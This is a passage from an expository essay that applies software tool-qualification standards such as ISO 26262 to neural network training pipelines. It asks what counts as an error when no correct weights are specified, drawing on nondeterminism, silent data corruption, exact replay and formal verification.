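# What counts as an error in neural network training when no correct weights are specified

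## What tool qualification means by an error, and what a training pipeline produces

In tool qualification, engineers gather the evidence that a safety standard requires before they may rely on a software tool's output. The practice comes from industries such as carmaking and aviation, where many other programs process the software before it runs in the finished product. The usual example is a compiler, which translates human-readable source code into instructions that a processor can execute. If the compiler translates wrongly, a car's brakes may fail even though the source code is correct.

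Software tools also produce neural networks. A training pipeline is all the software and hardware that turns data and a recipe into trained weights, the numbers that determine what the network does. The largest AI models, often called frontier models, have hundreds of billions of weights or more, and nobody can check them by reading them. Anyone who wants to rely on such a model therefore has reason to ask whether the pipeline could have made an error and whether anyone would have noticed, just as a car engineer asks about a compiler.

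For the compiler, "error" has a definite meaning. *The Qualification of Software Tools in Safety-Related Development* (Bagnara, 2021) uses a short C function that takes a number n and adds up `i & n` for every i from 0 to n − 1. The & is bitwise AND, which keeps only the binary digits that are 1 in both numbers. For n = 3 the sum is 0 + 1 + 2, so the function must return 3. If a compiler emits the processor's OR instruction instead of AND, the program returns 9. Anyone with the C language definition can show by hand that 9 is wrong, without knowing how the compiler works inside.

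Suppose next that someone runs a training pipeline twice, and one weight comes out as 0.0132 the first time and 0.0131 the second. No document states what that weight should have been. A damaged chip or a bug may have caused one of these values, but nobody could tell from the values alone.

A reference point is what we compare an output with when we call a difference an error. For the compiler, it is the language definition. For a training run, there are several candidates: an exact replay of the run, the algorithm the developers intended, a simpler program for the same computation, an expected loss curve, rules that all correct runs satisfy, and the developers' plan for the model. To judge these candidates, we first need to know what the safety standards require of a reference point and what a pipeline produces.

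### How ISO 26262 grades a tool

ISO 26262 is the international standard for the functional safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles. ISO (2018) describes it as an adaptation of IEC 61508, the generic standard from which many industries derive their own. It was not written for AI laboratories, but it is useful here because clause 11 of Part 8, on confidence in software tools, sets out step by step when engineers may trust what a tool produces. The 2018 edition is still the published one, although ISO's catalogue entry for *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018) marks it for revision.

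An evaluation under clause 11 covers only one use of a tool. Engineers record the tool's configuration, its use case, the environment in which it runs, and the product's highest Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), a risk grade from A to D. Because qualification holds only for a specific use, Bagnara dismisses talk of "certified tools" as a marketing hoax.

The engineers then determine the tool impact. They may choose TI1 if they can argue that a tool malfunction could neither introduce an error into a safety-related part nor cause the tool to miss an error already there. Otherwise the tool is TI2. A compiler is TI2 because its output goes into the car. A program that searches source code for mistakes is also TI2 because it can overlook one.

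The next classification is tool error detection, which Iskande's *ISO 26262 Essentials* divides into three classes. TD1 applies when there is high confidence that the process will prevent or detect "a malfunction and its corresponding erroneous output". TD2 applies when confidence is medium, and TD3 covers all other cases. The confidence can come from the tool itself, a later test or a colleague's review.

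Impact and detection together give the tool confidence level, or TCL. A TI1 tool gets TCL1 whatever its detection class. For a TI2 tool, TD1 leads to TCL1, TD2 to TCL2 and TD3 to TCL3. The name is a little misleading, because a higher level means that the tool needs more evidence, not that it has earned more confidence. At TCL1 no qualification is necessary. The German electrical manufacturers' association works through the case of a tool that generates C code from a graphical model, in ZVEI's *Software for Safety-Related Automotive Systems* (2020). The feared malfunction is a wrong translation, and the tool is TI2 throughout. Only the check on its output changes:

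| Check on the generated code | Detection | Level | Qualification needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | TD3 | TCL3 | Yes |
| Full verification with tests, reviews and static code analysis | TD1 | TCL1 | No |
| Full verification with a checker program specific to the generator | TD1 | TCL1 | No |
| A second generator, with a comparison of the two results | TD1 | TCL1 | No |

When a tool must be qualified, clause 11 gives four methods: a record of earlier use in comparable conditions, an assessment of how the supplier developed the tool, validation by testing, and development under a safety standard. Bagnara lists the last two as more strongly recommended for TCL3 tools in the two highest risk grades.

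Checking a tool's output is often easier than qualifying the tool. In *ISO 26262*, Slotosch, Wildmoser and colleagues analyzed a real chain of 37 automotive tools with 136 distinct uses. Under the existing process, 11 of the tools were at TCL2 or TCL3. After the team added checks, many as simple as having a person inspect the log of compiler calls, 10 of the 11 dropped to TCL1.

All of this assumes that somebody can tell erroneous output from correct output. Tool impact concerns errors that a malfunction might put into the product, and tool error detection concerns the chance of recognizing them. Bagnara describes validation as testing whether the tool complies with its functional specification. A long record of trouble-free use is evidence only if the users would have recognized trouble. Wildmoser, Philipps and Slotosch make the assumption explicit in *Determining Potential Errors in Tool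 Chains*. For them, a tool maps inputs to outputs, and a tool failure produces a wrong output for a valid input. An output is wrong when some part of it does not map correctly to the corresponding part of the input, so somebody has to know the correct mapping to identify a failure.

The assumption applies to the product as well as the tools. In *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017) drew on earlier work to point out that the standard assumes that each software component's behavior is fully specified, so that engineers can verify every refinement against its specification. They argued that using a training set in place of a specification violates this assumption, because a set of examples is necessarily incomplete.

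Under DO-330, aviation's document for tools, users write Tool Operational Requirements, which state what the tool must do in its intended use. FAS's *FTP 1044* discusses the objective that these be "complete, accurate, verifiable, and consistent." According to FAS's *FTP 1055*, a tool that could introduce an error needs no qualification if engineers verify its outputs independently of the tool. IEC 61508 sorts tools into classes T1 to T3. A T1 tool, such as a text editor without code generation, produces nothing that contributes to the executable program. A T2 tool is used for testing or verification, and can miss a defect but cannot create one. A T3 tool, such as a compiler, produces output that ends up in the program. Slotosch and colleagues note that the second edition of IEC 61508 classifies each tool in isolation and provides no way to avoid qualifying a T3 tool. The grading differs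 from that of ISO 26262, but "defect" and "verify" again presuppose a standard of correctness. Newer documents for AI, such as ISO/PAS 8800 for road vehicles, supplement these standards.

### Fault, error and failure

Part 1 of ISO 26262, its vocabulary, distinguishes between fault, error and failure, which are nearly interchangeable in everyday speech. *ISO 26262 Definitions*, a manual from the software maker Ansys, defines a fault as an abnormal condition that can cause an element or a whole system to fail. An error is a discrepancy between a computed, observed or measured value and the value that should be there. A failure, in the older wording that Ansys uses, is the loss of an element's ability to perform a function as required. The 2018 edition defines it as the termination of an intended behavior because a fault has manifested itself, and *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes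 for Automotive Systems* (2021) adopts that definition.

*Overlapping Error Correction Codes on Two-Dimensional Structures* (2025) gives the example of an AND gate with one input stuck at 0. The gate should output 1 only when both inputs are 1. The stuck input is a fault, and it can lie dormant for years because the gate is still right whenever the correct output is 0. The error appears when both inputs should be 1 and the gate outputs 0. A failure follows only if the wrong 0 makes the surrounding system depart from its specification.

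*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) warns that the meanings of "error" and "fault" differ between standards. It follows ISO/IEC/IEEE 24765, a software engineering vocabulary in which an error can be a human action and a fault is the manifestation of an error in the software. In that usage, a programmer's mistake is the error and the resulting bug is the fault. The ISO 26262 order, in which the fault comes first, suits a training pipeline better because a chip can develop a defect without anyone having made a mistake.

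The definition of error uses "the true, specified or theoretically correct value or condition" as its reference. The International Electrotechnical Commission uses the same phrase in Electropedia's *error* (2024). "True", "specified" and "theoretically correct" name three different references.

The true value is a fact about the world. If a car is moving at 50 km/h, a speed signal of zero is in error regardless of what anyone has written down. The specified value is the one given in a requirement or a language definition. The theoretically correct value comes from mathematics or physics and does not depend on any written requirement.

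A specified value can differ from the true or mathematically exact one. The square root of 2 has infinitely many digits, so no processor can store it exactly in its ordinary number format, and a specification may instead require the nearest number that the format can hold. A processor that returns that number makes no error relative to the specification, though the result differs slightly from the exact root. If a car's software is required to report any speed below 2 km/h as zero, the specified value is zero even when the true speed is 1 km/h. Ansys' manual similarly notes that performing a function as required differs from performing it as specified, so a failure can result from an incorrect specification.

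Compiler errors are judged almost entirely against the specified value, which takes some effort to pin down. The 1999 version of C leaves 112 behaviors to whoever builds the compiler. Since each allows at least two choices, Bagnara counts more than 2<sup>112</sup> possible dialects, and changing a single compiler option can select a different one. The language definition yields one answer for every program only after engineers fix the options.

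### What a training pipeline produces

The pipeline for a large language model starts with developers collecting text documents, filtering them, removing duplicates and deciding how much of each kind to use. A program called a tokenizer then cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a whole number from a fixed vocabulary. This stage outputs a very large collection of these numbers and the order in which the training run will read them.

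The weights start as random numbers. Training then repeats a single cycle hundreds of thousands of times or more, each time on a new batch of token sequences.

The cycle begins with the forward pass. The network takes in the tokens and, through long chains of multiplications and additions, computes the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next at each position. The text contains the actual next token, so the pipeline can score these predictions. The score is the loss, usually the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the actual next token. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.11, and 0.25 gives about 1.39. The pipeline averages the loss over the batch to get one number per cycle, and plotting these numbers over the whole run gives the loss curve.

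A second pass runs backward through the network and computes the gradient. The gradient contains one number for each weight, which is the rate at which the loss would change if that weight increased slightly.

The optimizer uses the gradient to change the weights. In the simplest version,

new weight = old weight − learning rate × gradient

where the learning rate is a small number that the developers choose. A weight of 0.5000 with a gradient of 0.2 and a learning rate of 0.001 becomes 0.4998. Optimizers for large models do more than this. AdamW, a common one, keeps two running averages for each weight, one of its recent gradients and one of their squares, and sets the size of the change from both. Its output is a new set of weights plus a new set of averages, which the next cycle needs.

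One chip could not hold a frontier model or train it in a reasonable time, so developers spread the work over thousands of chips. They can give each of several groups of chips a full copy of the model and a share of each batch, and the groups then exchange and average their gradients. They can also place different layers of the network on different chips, or divide a single large multiplication among several. Most big runs combine these methods. The averaged gradient is meant to match the one that a single sufficiently large chip would have computed, apart from rounding.

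The pipeline periodically saves a checkpoint so that the run can resume after a hardware failure. Each checkpoint holds the weights, the optimizer's averages, the position in the data and the state of the random number generators, all of which are needed to resume. For a model with 70 billion weights at two bytes each, the weights take up 140 gigabytes. AdamW keeps two averages per weight, and at four bytes each these take up another 560 gigabytes. A checkpoint is an output of the run, and it becomes an input when the run resumes from it.

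The resulting network continues text. To turn it into an assistant or an agent, developers usually train it further on examples of good answers and then apply reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to a task, and software called the reward code scores each one. The reward code may run tests on a program the model has written, compare a final number with a known solution, or use another network trained to predict human ratings. The optimizer then changes the weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely. This stage produces answers and scores as well as weights, and the answers serve as training data, so a mistake in the reward code alters what the model learns from then on. Salay and colleagues say that faults in a reward function fit within the existing guidelines of ISO 26262, even though the resulting hazards may be specific to machine learning.

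The last stage of the pipeline produces a file of weights, which goes into the product. In clause 11's terms, this file is the tool's output.

### Silent errors and test oracles

Some faults in a pipeline are easy to notice. The program crashes, or the loss turns into the special value that computers use for "not a number", and the run stops. A silent error is a fault that raises no crash or warning, so that training continues and usually looks normal. (The name is established, though by the definitions of ISO 26262 it is a fault and not an error.)

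Morovati, Nikanjam and Khomh (2024), in *Fault Localization in Deep Learning-based Software*, reprint a case from the programmers' forum Stack Overflow. A developer had written a network to sort texts into one of many categories. The script ran to the end, and the developer could report only bad performance. The fault lay in two settings, the loss function and the measure of accuracy. The loss function was binary cross-entropy, which scores each category as a separate yes-or-no question, but the last layer was built to choose one category from the whole set. Both settings are legitimate in other programs, so the software raised no error.

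Bad performance does not prove that a fault exists, either. Morovati and colleagues write that in ordinary software, a mismatch between expected and actual output indicates a fault. But a classifier that gets one picture wrong may come from a pipeline without faults, because trained networks make some mistakes anyway. When there is a fault, it can be in the developers' own code, the underlying software framework or the data.

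Such cases lack what software testers call a test oracle, a procedure that decides whether a program's output is right. An oracle can be a table of known answers, a second program or a person with the relevant knowledge. For a tool that packs files into an archive, Wildmoser and colleagues describe an oracle that takes very little effort, which is to unpack the archive and compare the files with the originals. For a compiler, Slotosch and colleagues run the compiled code on test inputs and compare the results with reference values. Each successful check in ZVEI's code generator example also depends on an oracle, and the second generator serves as one only as long as the two generators do not fail in the same way. Slotosch and colleagues warn that independently sold tools can fail in the same way when they share a component.

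A training pipeline that makes weights for a safety-related product is TI2 because the weights go into the product. Its tool confidence level (TCL) then depends on tool error detection, which depends on what oracle its users have. *Organization of machine learning based product development as per ISO 26262* (2019) applied this classification in outline to training frameworks and training procedures. It judged the errors that such tools introduce hard to detect by other means, and expected that several of the tools could be classified as TCL2 or TCL3.

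## Whether correct weights exist: many acceptable results and the exact replay of one run

The most direct test oracle for a training pipeline would be a document that lists the correct weights. The argument that nobody could write such a document has four premises. Nobody can find the target weights without running the pipeline. Many different sets of weights compute the same function. Runs that differ only in their random choices produce networks that behave differently. Parallel hardware can produce different weights even without those random choices. The strongest reply is that once developers fix every detail of a run, including the order of its additions, only one result is correct, and they can obtain it by repeating the run.

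### Programs written to find the answer

In 1982 the computer scientist Elaine Weyuker described what she called non-testable programs. A program is non-testable if no oracle (a means of checking whether its output is right) exists for it, or if checking the output is possible in theory but too difficult in practice. One kind is a program that people write to find an answer they do not know.

A training pipeline is a program of this kind. For Bagnara's short C function, anyone can work out on paper that the answer is 3. Developers have no comparable way to work out the weights that make a large network predict text well, so they run the pipeline and use the weights it produces.

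This premise does not show that there is no correct value. Nobody can name a digit of pi beyond those already computed without running a program, yet the definition of pi determines that digit, and a program that prints a different one is wrong. If the only way to find a value is to compute it, checking it takes a lot of computation.

### Many sets of weights for one function

A tiny network might have one input, two hidden units and one output. Each hidden unit multiplies the input by one weight, replaces the product with zero if it is negative, and multiplies the result by a second weight. The output is the sum of the two units' contributions. In this example, unit A has weights 3 and 0.5, and unit B has weights 1 and −1. For an input of 2, A contributes 2 × 3 × 0.5 = 3 and B contributes 2 × 1 × (−1) = −2, so the output is 1.

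Swapping the two units along with their weights changes the file of weights, which now begins with 1 instead of 3, but the output stays the same for every input. A layer with n hidden units has n! such orderings, so four units have 24. For a layer of 4,096 units, the number of orderings has about 13,000 digits, and developers could reorder each layer of a deep network separately.

Similarly, two compilers can translate one C function into different instructions and both be right, because the language definition constrains what the program does, not which instructions it uses. An oracle for weights could likewise accept every reordering of a correct network. The existence of many acceptable results therefore rules out only the crudest test, a comparison with one fixed list of numbers. It also means that a large measured distance between two sets of weights doesn't show that they define different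 networks.

### Runs that differ only in chance

Training pipelines use random numbers to set the initial weights and to order the training examples. These numbers come from a generator, and one starting number, the seed, determines its whole sequence. With a new seed, the same recipe produces a different network.

Pham, Qian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems and Opportunities in Training Deep Learning Software Systems*, trained the small image classifier LeNet5 16 times with identical settings but without fixing the random seeds. The networks' accuracy ranged from 8.6% to 99.0%, and four stayed below 20%. Even without such failed runs, the gap between the best and worst networks reached 10.8 percentage points for a related classifier, LeNet1.

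Differences in test accuracy can overstate how much the networks differ in quality. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* reports that repeated training runs on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, vary little in performance on the wider population of images from which the test set comes. Much of the spread in test accuracy arises because each network happens to get different test images right.

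Networks with similar accuracy can still behave differently. Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, fine-tuned the 7-billion-weight language model Mistral-7B twice on MathQA, a set of multiple-choice mathematics questions. Both runs used sound hardware and differed only in the seed that shuffles the training examples. The two models scored 37.2% and 38.8% but gave different answers to 57% of the questions. On OpenbookQA, a set of science questions, they scored 83.8% and 86.3% and disagreed on 19%.

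A training pipeline is usually called underspecified when it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data similar to the training data but may behave differently elsewhere. The term comes from *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020). The training recipe does not single out any of these models. Developers who train several with different random seeds and release one are choosing among results they consider legitimate.

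This premise distinguishes weights from compiled code. Two correct translations of a C program produce the same output wherever the language definition determines it. The two MathQA models give different answers to more than half of the questions, and no requirement identifies either one as the intended model.

### Why runs with the same seed can still differ

Computers store most of the numbers in training as floating-point numbers, which have a fixed number of significant digits. The 32-bit format, fp32, keeps 24 binary digits, or about seven decimal ones. Near 100 million, neighboring fp32 numbers are 8 apart, so the format has no way to hold 99,999,999. Adding three numbers in two different orders then gives two different sums:

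(10<sup>8</sup> − 10<sup>8</sup>) + 1 = 0 + 1 = 1

10<sup>8</sup> + (−10<sup>8</sup> + 1) = 10<sup>8</sup> − 10<sup>8</sup> = 0

In the second line, −10<sup>8</sup> + 1 should be −99,999,999, but the processor rounds it to −10<sup>8</sup>, losing the 1. Most rounding differences in training are far smaller, often a change in the last digit. But each cycle starts from the weights of the previous cycle, so a tiny difference early in a run can grow.

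Most large models train on graphics processors (GPUs), which perform thousands of additions at once. When several threads of computation add to the same memory location, the hardware performs the additions one at a time, in no guaranteed order. Some software libraries add further variation because, by default, they time several versions of an operation at the start of a run and use the fastest, which can differ from run to run.

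Pham and colleagues measured the effect on WRN-28-10, an image classifier larger than the LeNet networks. They trained it 16 times with the same seeds, libraries and type of GPU. Accuracy ranged from 77.3% to 80.2% overall, and from 38.1% to 90.5% on pictures of camels. When the same team surveyed 901 researchers and engineers, 83.8% did not know or were not sure that the implementation alone could cause such variation. Morin and Willetts (2020), in *Non-Determinism in TensorFlow ResNets*, compared the two sources of variation directly in another family of image networks. The standard deviation of test accuracy was 0.027 with different seeds and 0.02 with fixed seeds.

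These networks are small and the software is old, so the percentages shouldn't be applied to a frontier model, but the mechanism does carry over. *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes training at ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, where large jobs average their gradients over a network that connects many GPUs. If a network card fails, the communication software may switch to a different route, which changes the order in which it adds the gradients. When the team ran one training configuration over five network layouts, the losses differed.

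### The reply: one correct result for a fully fixed run

Given two numbers and a rounding rule, an addition has one result. If developers fix the seed, the data order, the type of chip and the order of every operation, the first training cycle has only one correct outcome. Each later cycle starts from the outcome of the one before, so it also has only one correct outcome. The final weights therefore have what ISO 26262 calls a theoretically correct value, which is the value that a machine without defects would compute from the same program and inputs. Nobody has to know this value in advance, because an exact replay, meaning a second execution that reproduces every bit of the result, can supply it.

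In *OpGuard*, Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026) propose bit-for-bit agreement between two runs as a correctness oracle for training. Their system computes a short fingerprint of the numbers that enter and leave each major operation of the model, then compares the two runs' fingerprints to find the first mismatch. They prefer exact agreement to a tolerance because a difference of 0.0001 may be harmless in one quantity and the sign of a serious bug in another. The method requires that the two runs implement the same mathematics, that engineers remove harmless sources of variation beforehand, and that the points of comparison correspond to real steps of the model. Zhou and colleagues treat any remaining variation as a possible bug.

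In 2020, Pham and colleagues thought that fully deterministic training might mean running everything on a single processor thread, which for many models would take months or years. Zheng and colleagues do it on production clusters by controlling each source of variation separately:

| Source of variation | Control |
|---|---|
| Random numbers for weights, data order and similar choices | Record the sequences or generate them again from the same seed |
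| Libraries that pick the fastest version of an operation | Switch the selection off and keep one version |
| Threads that add to the same memory location | Make them add in a fixed order, rewriting the operation if necessary |
| Communication software that adapts to the network | Lock the method, the number of channels and the order of messages |

The training still shuffles its data, so it remains random in the ordinary sense, but the shuffle is repeatable. Zheng and colleagues report that repeatability adds less than 0.01% to the time per training step and that debugging time fell by 70%. The first figure covers only running time on ByteDance's own software, not the labor of rewriting operations.

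Data center operators already use small replays to check hardware. On the cloud platform that Ma and colleagues studied, each server, or node, must complete a short training run whose correct output the operator has computed in advance, and any deviation marks the node as faulty. ByteDance applies the same idea to jobs in progress. When a job behaves strangely, Zheng and colleagues' system SDCHunter splits the cluster in half, feeds both halves the same data from the last checkpoint, and compares fingerprints of the results passed from one group of layers to the next. This takes fewer than 100 training steps. Within an hour, the job can resume without the suspect machines, while a finer comparison elsewhere identifies the defective GPU.

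An outside auditor could check a training run in a similar way. The developer would hand over the code, data, settings and two successive checkpoints, and the auditor would rerun the training steps between them on equivalent hardware. If the result matched the second checkpoint bit for bit, that would be strong evidence that the stated recipe led from the first checkpoint to the second, but the auditor would still have to judge the recipe itself by other means.

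### Faulty hardware

Exact replay is most useful against silent data corruption, a wrong result from faulty hardware that no hardware check reports. Error-correcting codes in memory chips catch many flipped bits, but they can miss errors caused by a defect in the circuits that multiply and add.

Ma and colleagues obtained 15 nodes that had failed a cloud provider's tests because of such corruption, and 15 that had passed. All the healthy nodes gave identical results for identical computations. The team could therefore train the same model on a faulty and a healthy node side by side and attribute every differing bit to the fault.

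They measured the damage at three levels. To isolate single computations, they compared the output of each block of the network on the faulty and healthy nodes, then overwrote the faulty node's values with the healthy ones so that errors could not build up. On the worst node, 2.9% of the values in one type of computation were wrong. On other nodes, errors were extremely rare or did not appear in this setup. Next, they let each training step finish before correcting the weights. The difference between the faulty and healthy gradients was at most 5.1% of the healthy gradient's size, and below 2% on most nodes.

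Finally, Ma and colleagues stopped correcting the errors and let them accumulate. During pre-training, the faulty nodes' loss curves nearly matched the healthy node's, but their weights drifted steadily away. One node computed without error for about 450 steps, then began to drift too. Most nodes drifted at similar rates, even though some produced far more wrong values than others. Ma and colleagues conclude that a corrupted value matters mainly because it pushes training onto a slightly different path, and training itself then widens the gap. A harmless change in the order of additions would presumably have a similar effect.

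Fine-tuning gave a more worrying result. Most models from faulty nodes did about as well as the healthy one, but on CosmosQA, a reading comprehension task, one scored zero after its loss jumped near the end of training. The healthy model scored 90.8%. Models from two other faulty nodes had similar jumps earlier in training and recovered.

The study trained each model entirely on one faulty node, whereas a defective GPU in a large job is one among thousands. Later work suggests that where and when a fault occurs matters. Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *TrainSDC*, injected artificial faults into two models of about a billion weights or fewer. In the forward pass, faults in the part of the attention mechanism that decides which tokens are relevant to one another caused lasting deviations. *Connecting the Impact of Silent Data Corruption with Different Training Characteristics*, which used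 real defective hardware, links the damage to how stable training is when the corruption occurs. Altenbernd and Wiesner (2026), in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, found that recomputing the latest training step was an effective remedy if a detector flagged the suspicious update.

Silent data corruption occurs regularly in large training runs. Ma and colleagues cite Meta's report that it interrupted Llama 3 training six times in 54 days, and Google's estimate of one event every week or two during the training of Gemini. Lei, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale*, counted 18 incidents and 13 faulty GPUs in 35 million GPU-hours at ByteDance. At that rate, a job on 10,000 GPUs would have an incident about every eight days. Their detector adds 0.86% to the running time. It keeps this overhead low partly by comparing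 intermediate results that training often already computes twice to save memory, and that should match on sound hardware.

Testing the chips before use does not remove the problem. Only a quarter of the corruption cases that Zheng and colleagues tracked were detected before deployment, and 40% appeared around a year after it. Standard diagnostic tools found 30% of the GPUs known to be defective, and a common stress test found 20%. SDCHunter found all of them, but that figure excludes defects that no method has discovered. Its 91% coverage of deliberately injected faults is more informative.

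Comparison with a good run can also expose some software bugs. Zhou and colleagues describe a job on about a thousand GPUs that raised an alarm after more than 3,000 steps. Engineers spent five days on it without progress. The cause was a race condition, a bug in which the result depends on which thread finishes first, and it damaged a few rows of numbers on one GPU under rare conditions. The losses of the faulty run and a correct one were equal at step 3,080 and differed by 0.00001 at the next step, too little to see on a graph.

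### A resumed run that lost its step count

Long runs stop and restart from checkpoints, and a restart can fail to restore everything the run needs. *Plumbline* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which describes Amazon's system for validating training software, reports such a case with the model GLM-5.3-Flash. The pipeline kept the optimizer's data in ordinary computer memory to save GPU memory. After a restart, the optimizer had its data but had lost its count of the steps already taken, and training continued without an error message.

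The step count matters because optimizers like AdamW use it to correct their running averages. Both averages start at zero, so they are too small at first, and the optimizer scales them up by a factor that shrinks toward 1 as the count grows. With common settings, the factor at the first step is 10 for the average of the gradients and 1,000 for the average of their squares. If the count is reset to zero but the averages are kept, the optimizer scales up averages that are already full-sized. The change to each weight is proportional to the first average divided by the square root of the second, so the next change is about 10 / √1000, or a third, of its proper size, and the error fades only as the new count grows.

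In Wen and colleagues' test, the loss of the resumed run differed from that of an uninterrupted run by up to 3.7%, while repeated uninterrupted runs differed from one another by at most 0.02%. Because the uninterrupted runs are all taken to be correct, 0.02% is the noise floor. The resumed run's difference was more than a hundred times larger, so engineers could recognize the fault without an exact replay.

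Wen and colleagues caught the problem without a second run, by comparing the state of every process right after a restart with its state right after the save, bit by bit. For this one stage of the pipeline, the correct output is known exactly, because loading a checkpoint should restore what the pipeline saved. They found five silent faults of this type, in components such as the learning-rate schedule and the position in the data, and this comparison was the first check to detect each of them.

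### What an exact replay cannot settle

If the engineers had instead restarted the faulty GLM run twice from the same checkpoint, on sound hardware with every source of variation fixed, both runs would have lost the step count and produced bit-for-bit identical weights. An exact replay runs the same program on the same inputs, so it repeats every deterministic software bug, such as a wrong formula or setting. It can expose a race condition because race conditions behave differently from run to run.

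A mismatch between two executions does not show which one is faulty, so Zheng and colleagues run a third copy on spare machines and take the majority result. This works if defects are rare and independent. If all copies were corrupted in the same way, they would agree and the error would go unnoticed. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge this and fall back on machines known to be good and on the manufacturer's diagnostics. A design flaw shared by every chip of one type would be even harder to detect, since its effects would be part of the expected result.

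Agreement is also weak evidence that a particular machine is sound. Lei and colleagues ran a small language-model training job 50 times on a GPU they knew was faulty, and only one run showed a divergent loss. Among ByteDance's defective GPUs, the share of replays that produced a wrong value ranged from 0.000001% to 100%. Replaying a whole frontier run would take as much computation as the original, so engineers replay short windows, usually after something looks wrong.

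The result of a training run also depends on hardware. Zheng and colleagues ran the same training configuration on 64 and on 128 GPUs and found that changing the number of GPUs affected the loss more than a defective GPU did. *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) reports different results on different GPU models and with different versions of the software framework PyTorch. So when a long job loses machines and continues on fewer, its correct bit pattern is defined only relative to a record of when each machine dropped out.

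Engineers can remove some of this dependence by using the same order of addition in every layout. *Different Parallelism, Same Bits*, a 2026 paper on reinforcement learning for language models, aims for bitwise-identical results across different ways of dividing the work. Reinforcement learning also usually uses one program to generate answers and another to train on them. vLLM's *No More Train-Inference Mismatch* demonstrates a run with a 1.7-billion-weight model in which the numbers from both programs match bit for bit.

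Such work makes replay more useful, but it also shows a limit of the reply. Someone has to choose the order of addition, usually for speed and convenience. Another order would have been just as legitimate and would have led to different weights and different answers to many individual questions. The one correct bit pattern is correct relative to that choice, just as a compiler's output is correct relative to its options. But a compiler's users can consult the language definition to learn what each option should do to their program, while nobody can say how using 128 GPUs instead of 64 should change a model's answers.

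### Equal loss, different weights

In Ma and colleagues' pre-training experiment, a defective node trained a model to practically the same loss as a healthy node, but with different weights. It is hard to say whether those weights contain an error.

Under ISO 26262, the defective circuit is a fault, and each wrong product or sum is an error because it differs from the theoretically correct value. The final weights are also in error if they are compared with an exact replay on sound hardware. Their distance from the healthy weights does not measure harm, because networks with very different weights can compute the same function. The fine-tuning experiments also gave little evidence of failure, since models from faulty nodes generally disagreed with the healthy model no more often than a model trained with another seed did. On MathQA, for example, one faulty node's model answered 42% of the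 questions differently from the healthy model, compared with 57% for the model trained with another seed. However, the model that scored zero on CosmosQA had plainly failed.

The evidence is weak that this sort of corruption amounts to an unplanned change of seed that developers can ignore. It comes from six multiple-choice tasks, which would not reveal a rare change in behavior, and from 15 nodes whose defects differed widely. Developers also accept the variation between seeds when they write the recipe and can measure it by training again, but neither is true of a defective multiplier they do not know about.

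So the corrupted weights do contain an error, but "error" here describes how they came about. Another run could have reached equally good weights, or even the same ones, without any error.

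## Errors as departures from the intended algorithm

Every restart of the GLM-5.3-Flash run would lose the step count again, so comparing restarts with each other cannot reveal the fault. Comparing the resumed run with the published AdamW formula can, because the formula uses the true number of steps. This comparison does not require knowing the correct weights.

Developers intend a training pipeline to carry out an algorithm that they or others have stated in a formula, paper or design document. This algorithm specifies how to produce the weights, though not what their values should be. On this view, an error is a step in which the pipeline departs from what the algorithm prescribes for the same inputs. Weights, whatever their values, are correct if every step that produced them was correct.

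Software engineers already define errors in roughly this way. Morovati, Nikanjam and colleagues (2023), in *Bug Characterization in Machine Learning-based Systems*, define a software bug as a problem that makes the developed functionality differ from the defined requirements. For a training pipeline, the requirements specify the procedure but not what the trained network does. Humbatova, Jahangirova and colleagues (2019) point out in *Taxonomy of Real Faults in Deep Learning Systems* that a network can deviate from expected behavior even when the code is free of bugs, for instance because the training set was unbalanced. On the intended-algorithm view, an unbalanced training set is an error only if the written procedure called for balanced data.

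In 1950 Alan Turing distinguished errors of functioning from errors of conclusion. In an error of functioning, a mechanical or electrical fault makes a machine behave differently from how it was designed to. An error of conclusion can arise only when someone attaches a meaning to the output, as when a machine types a false equation. A file of weights is not a statement, so it cannot be false. But developers attach a meaning to the intermediate results of training. They take numbers that the pipeline computes to be the gradient of the loss, and they can be wrong about that.

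### A training system with a proof

The best support for this view is Certigrad, a training system that Selsam, Liang and Dill (2017) present in *Developing Bug-Free Machine Learning Systems With Formal Mathematics*. They wrote it in Lean, a language for both programs and mathematical proofs, in which a small program checks every step of a proof.

They explain the method with the softplus function, log(1 + e<sup>x</sup>). Suppose a programmer writes its derivative as 1/(1 + e<sup>x</sup>). At x = 0 this gives the right answer, 0.5, so a test at that point would pass. At x = 2 it gives 0.119 instead of 0.881. Anyone trying to prove in Lean that the program is right for every x would eventually have to show that 1/(1 + e<sup>x</sup>) equals e<sup>x</sup>/(1 + e<sup>x</sup>). This is false, so the proof cannot be completed, but the right-hand side of the equation is the correct derivative.

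Certigrad trains networks that contain random steps. The loss of such a network is an average over random draws, and the system estimates its gradient from samples. The main theorem is that for every network g built from the system's components, with parameters θ,

E[bprop(g, θ, X)] = ∇<sub>θ</sub> E[cost(g, X)]

Here X stands for all the values that arise when the network runs, cost adds up the loss terms, bprop is the program that computes the gradient, and E is the average over the random draws. So the computed gradient is unbiased, meaning it is right on average, although a single estimate may be far off.

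The theorem holds only if the network is well formed, the derivatives and integrals exist, and the order of differentiation and integration can be swapped. Selsam and colleagues found some of these conditions only because the proof failed without them. They also assumed standard facts about real numbers, integrals and derivatives instead of deriving them. Such assumptions need care, because assuming x/x = 1 without excluding x = 0 is enough to prove that 0 equals 1. While proving that a faster version of the gradient code was equivalent to a simple one, they found two mistakes in the faster version, even though it was short.

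The proof holds for real numbers with infinitely many digits, but the running system uses floating-point numbers, and Selsam and colleagues concede that this technically invalidates the specification. The system also uses Eigen, an outside library that they did not verify, for its matrix operations. The main theorem covers the gradient but not the optimizer that uses it. In a trial on images of handwritten digits, Certigrad reduced the loss at the same rate as Google's TensorFlow framework and took 7% longer per pass through the data.

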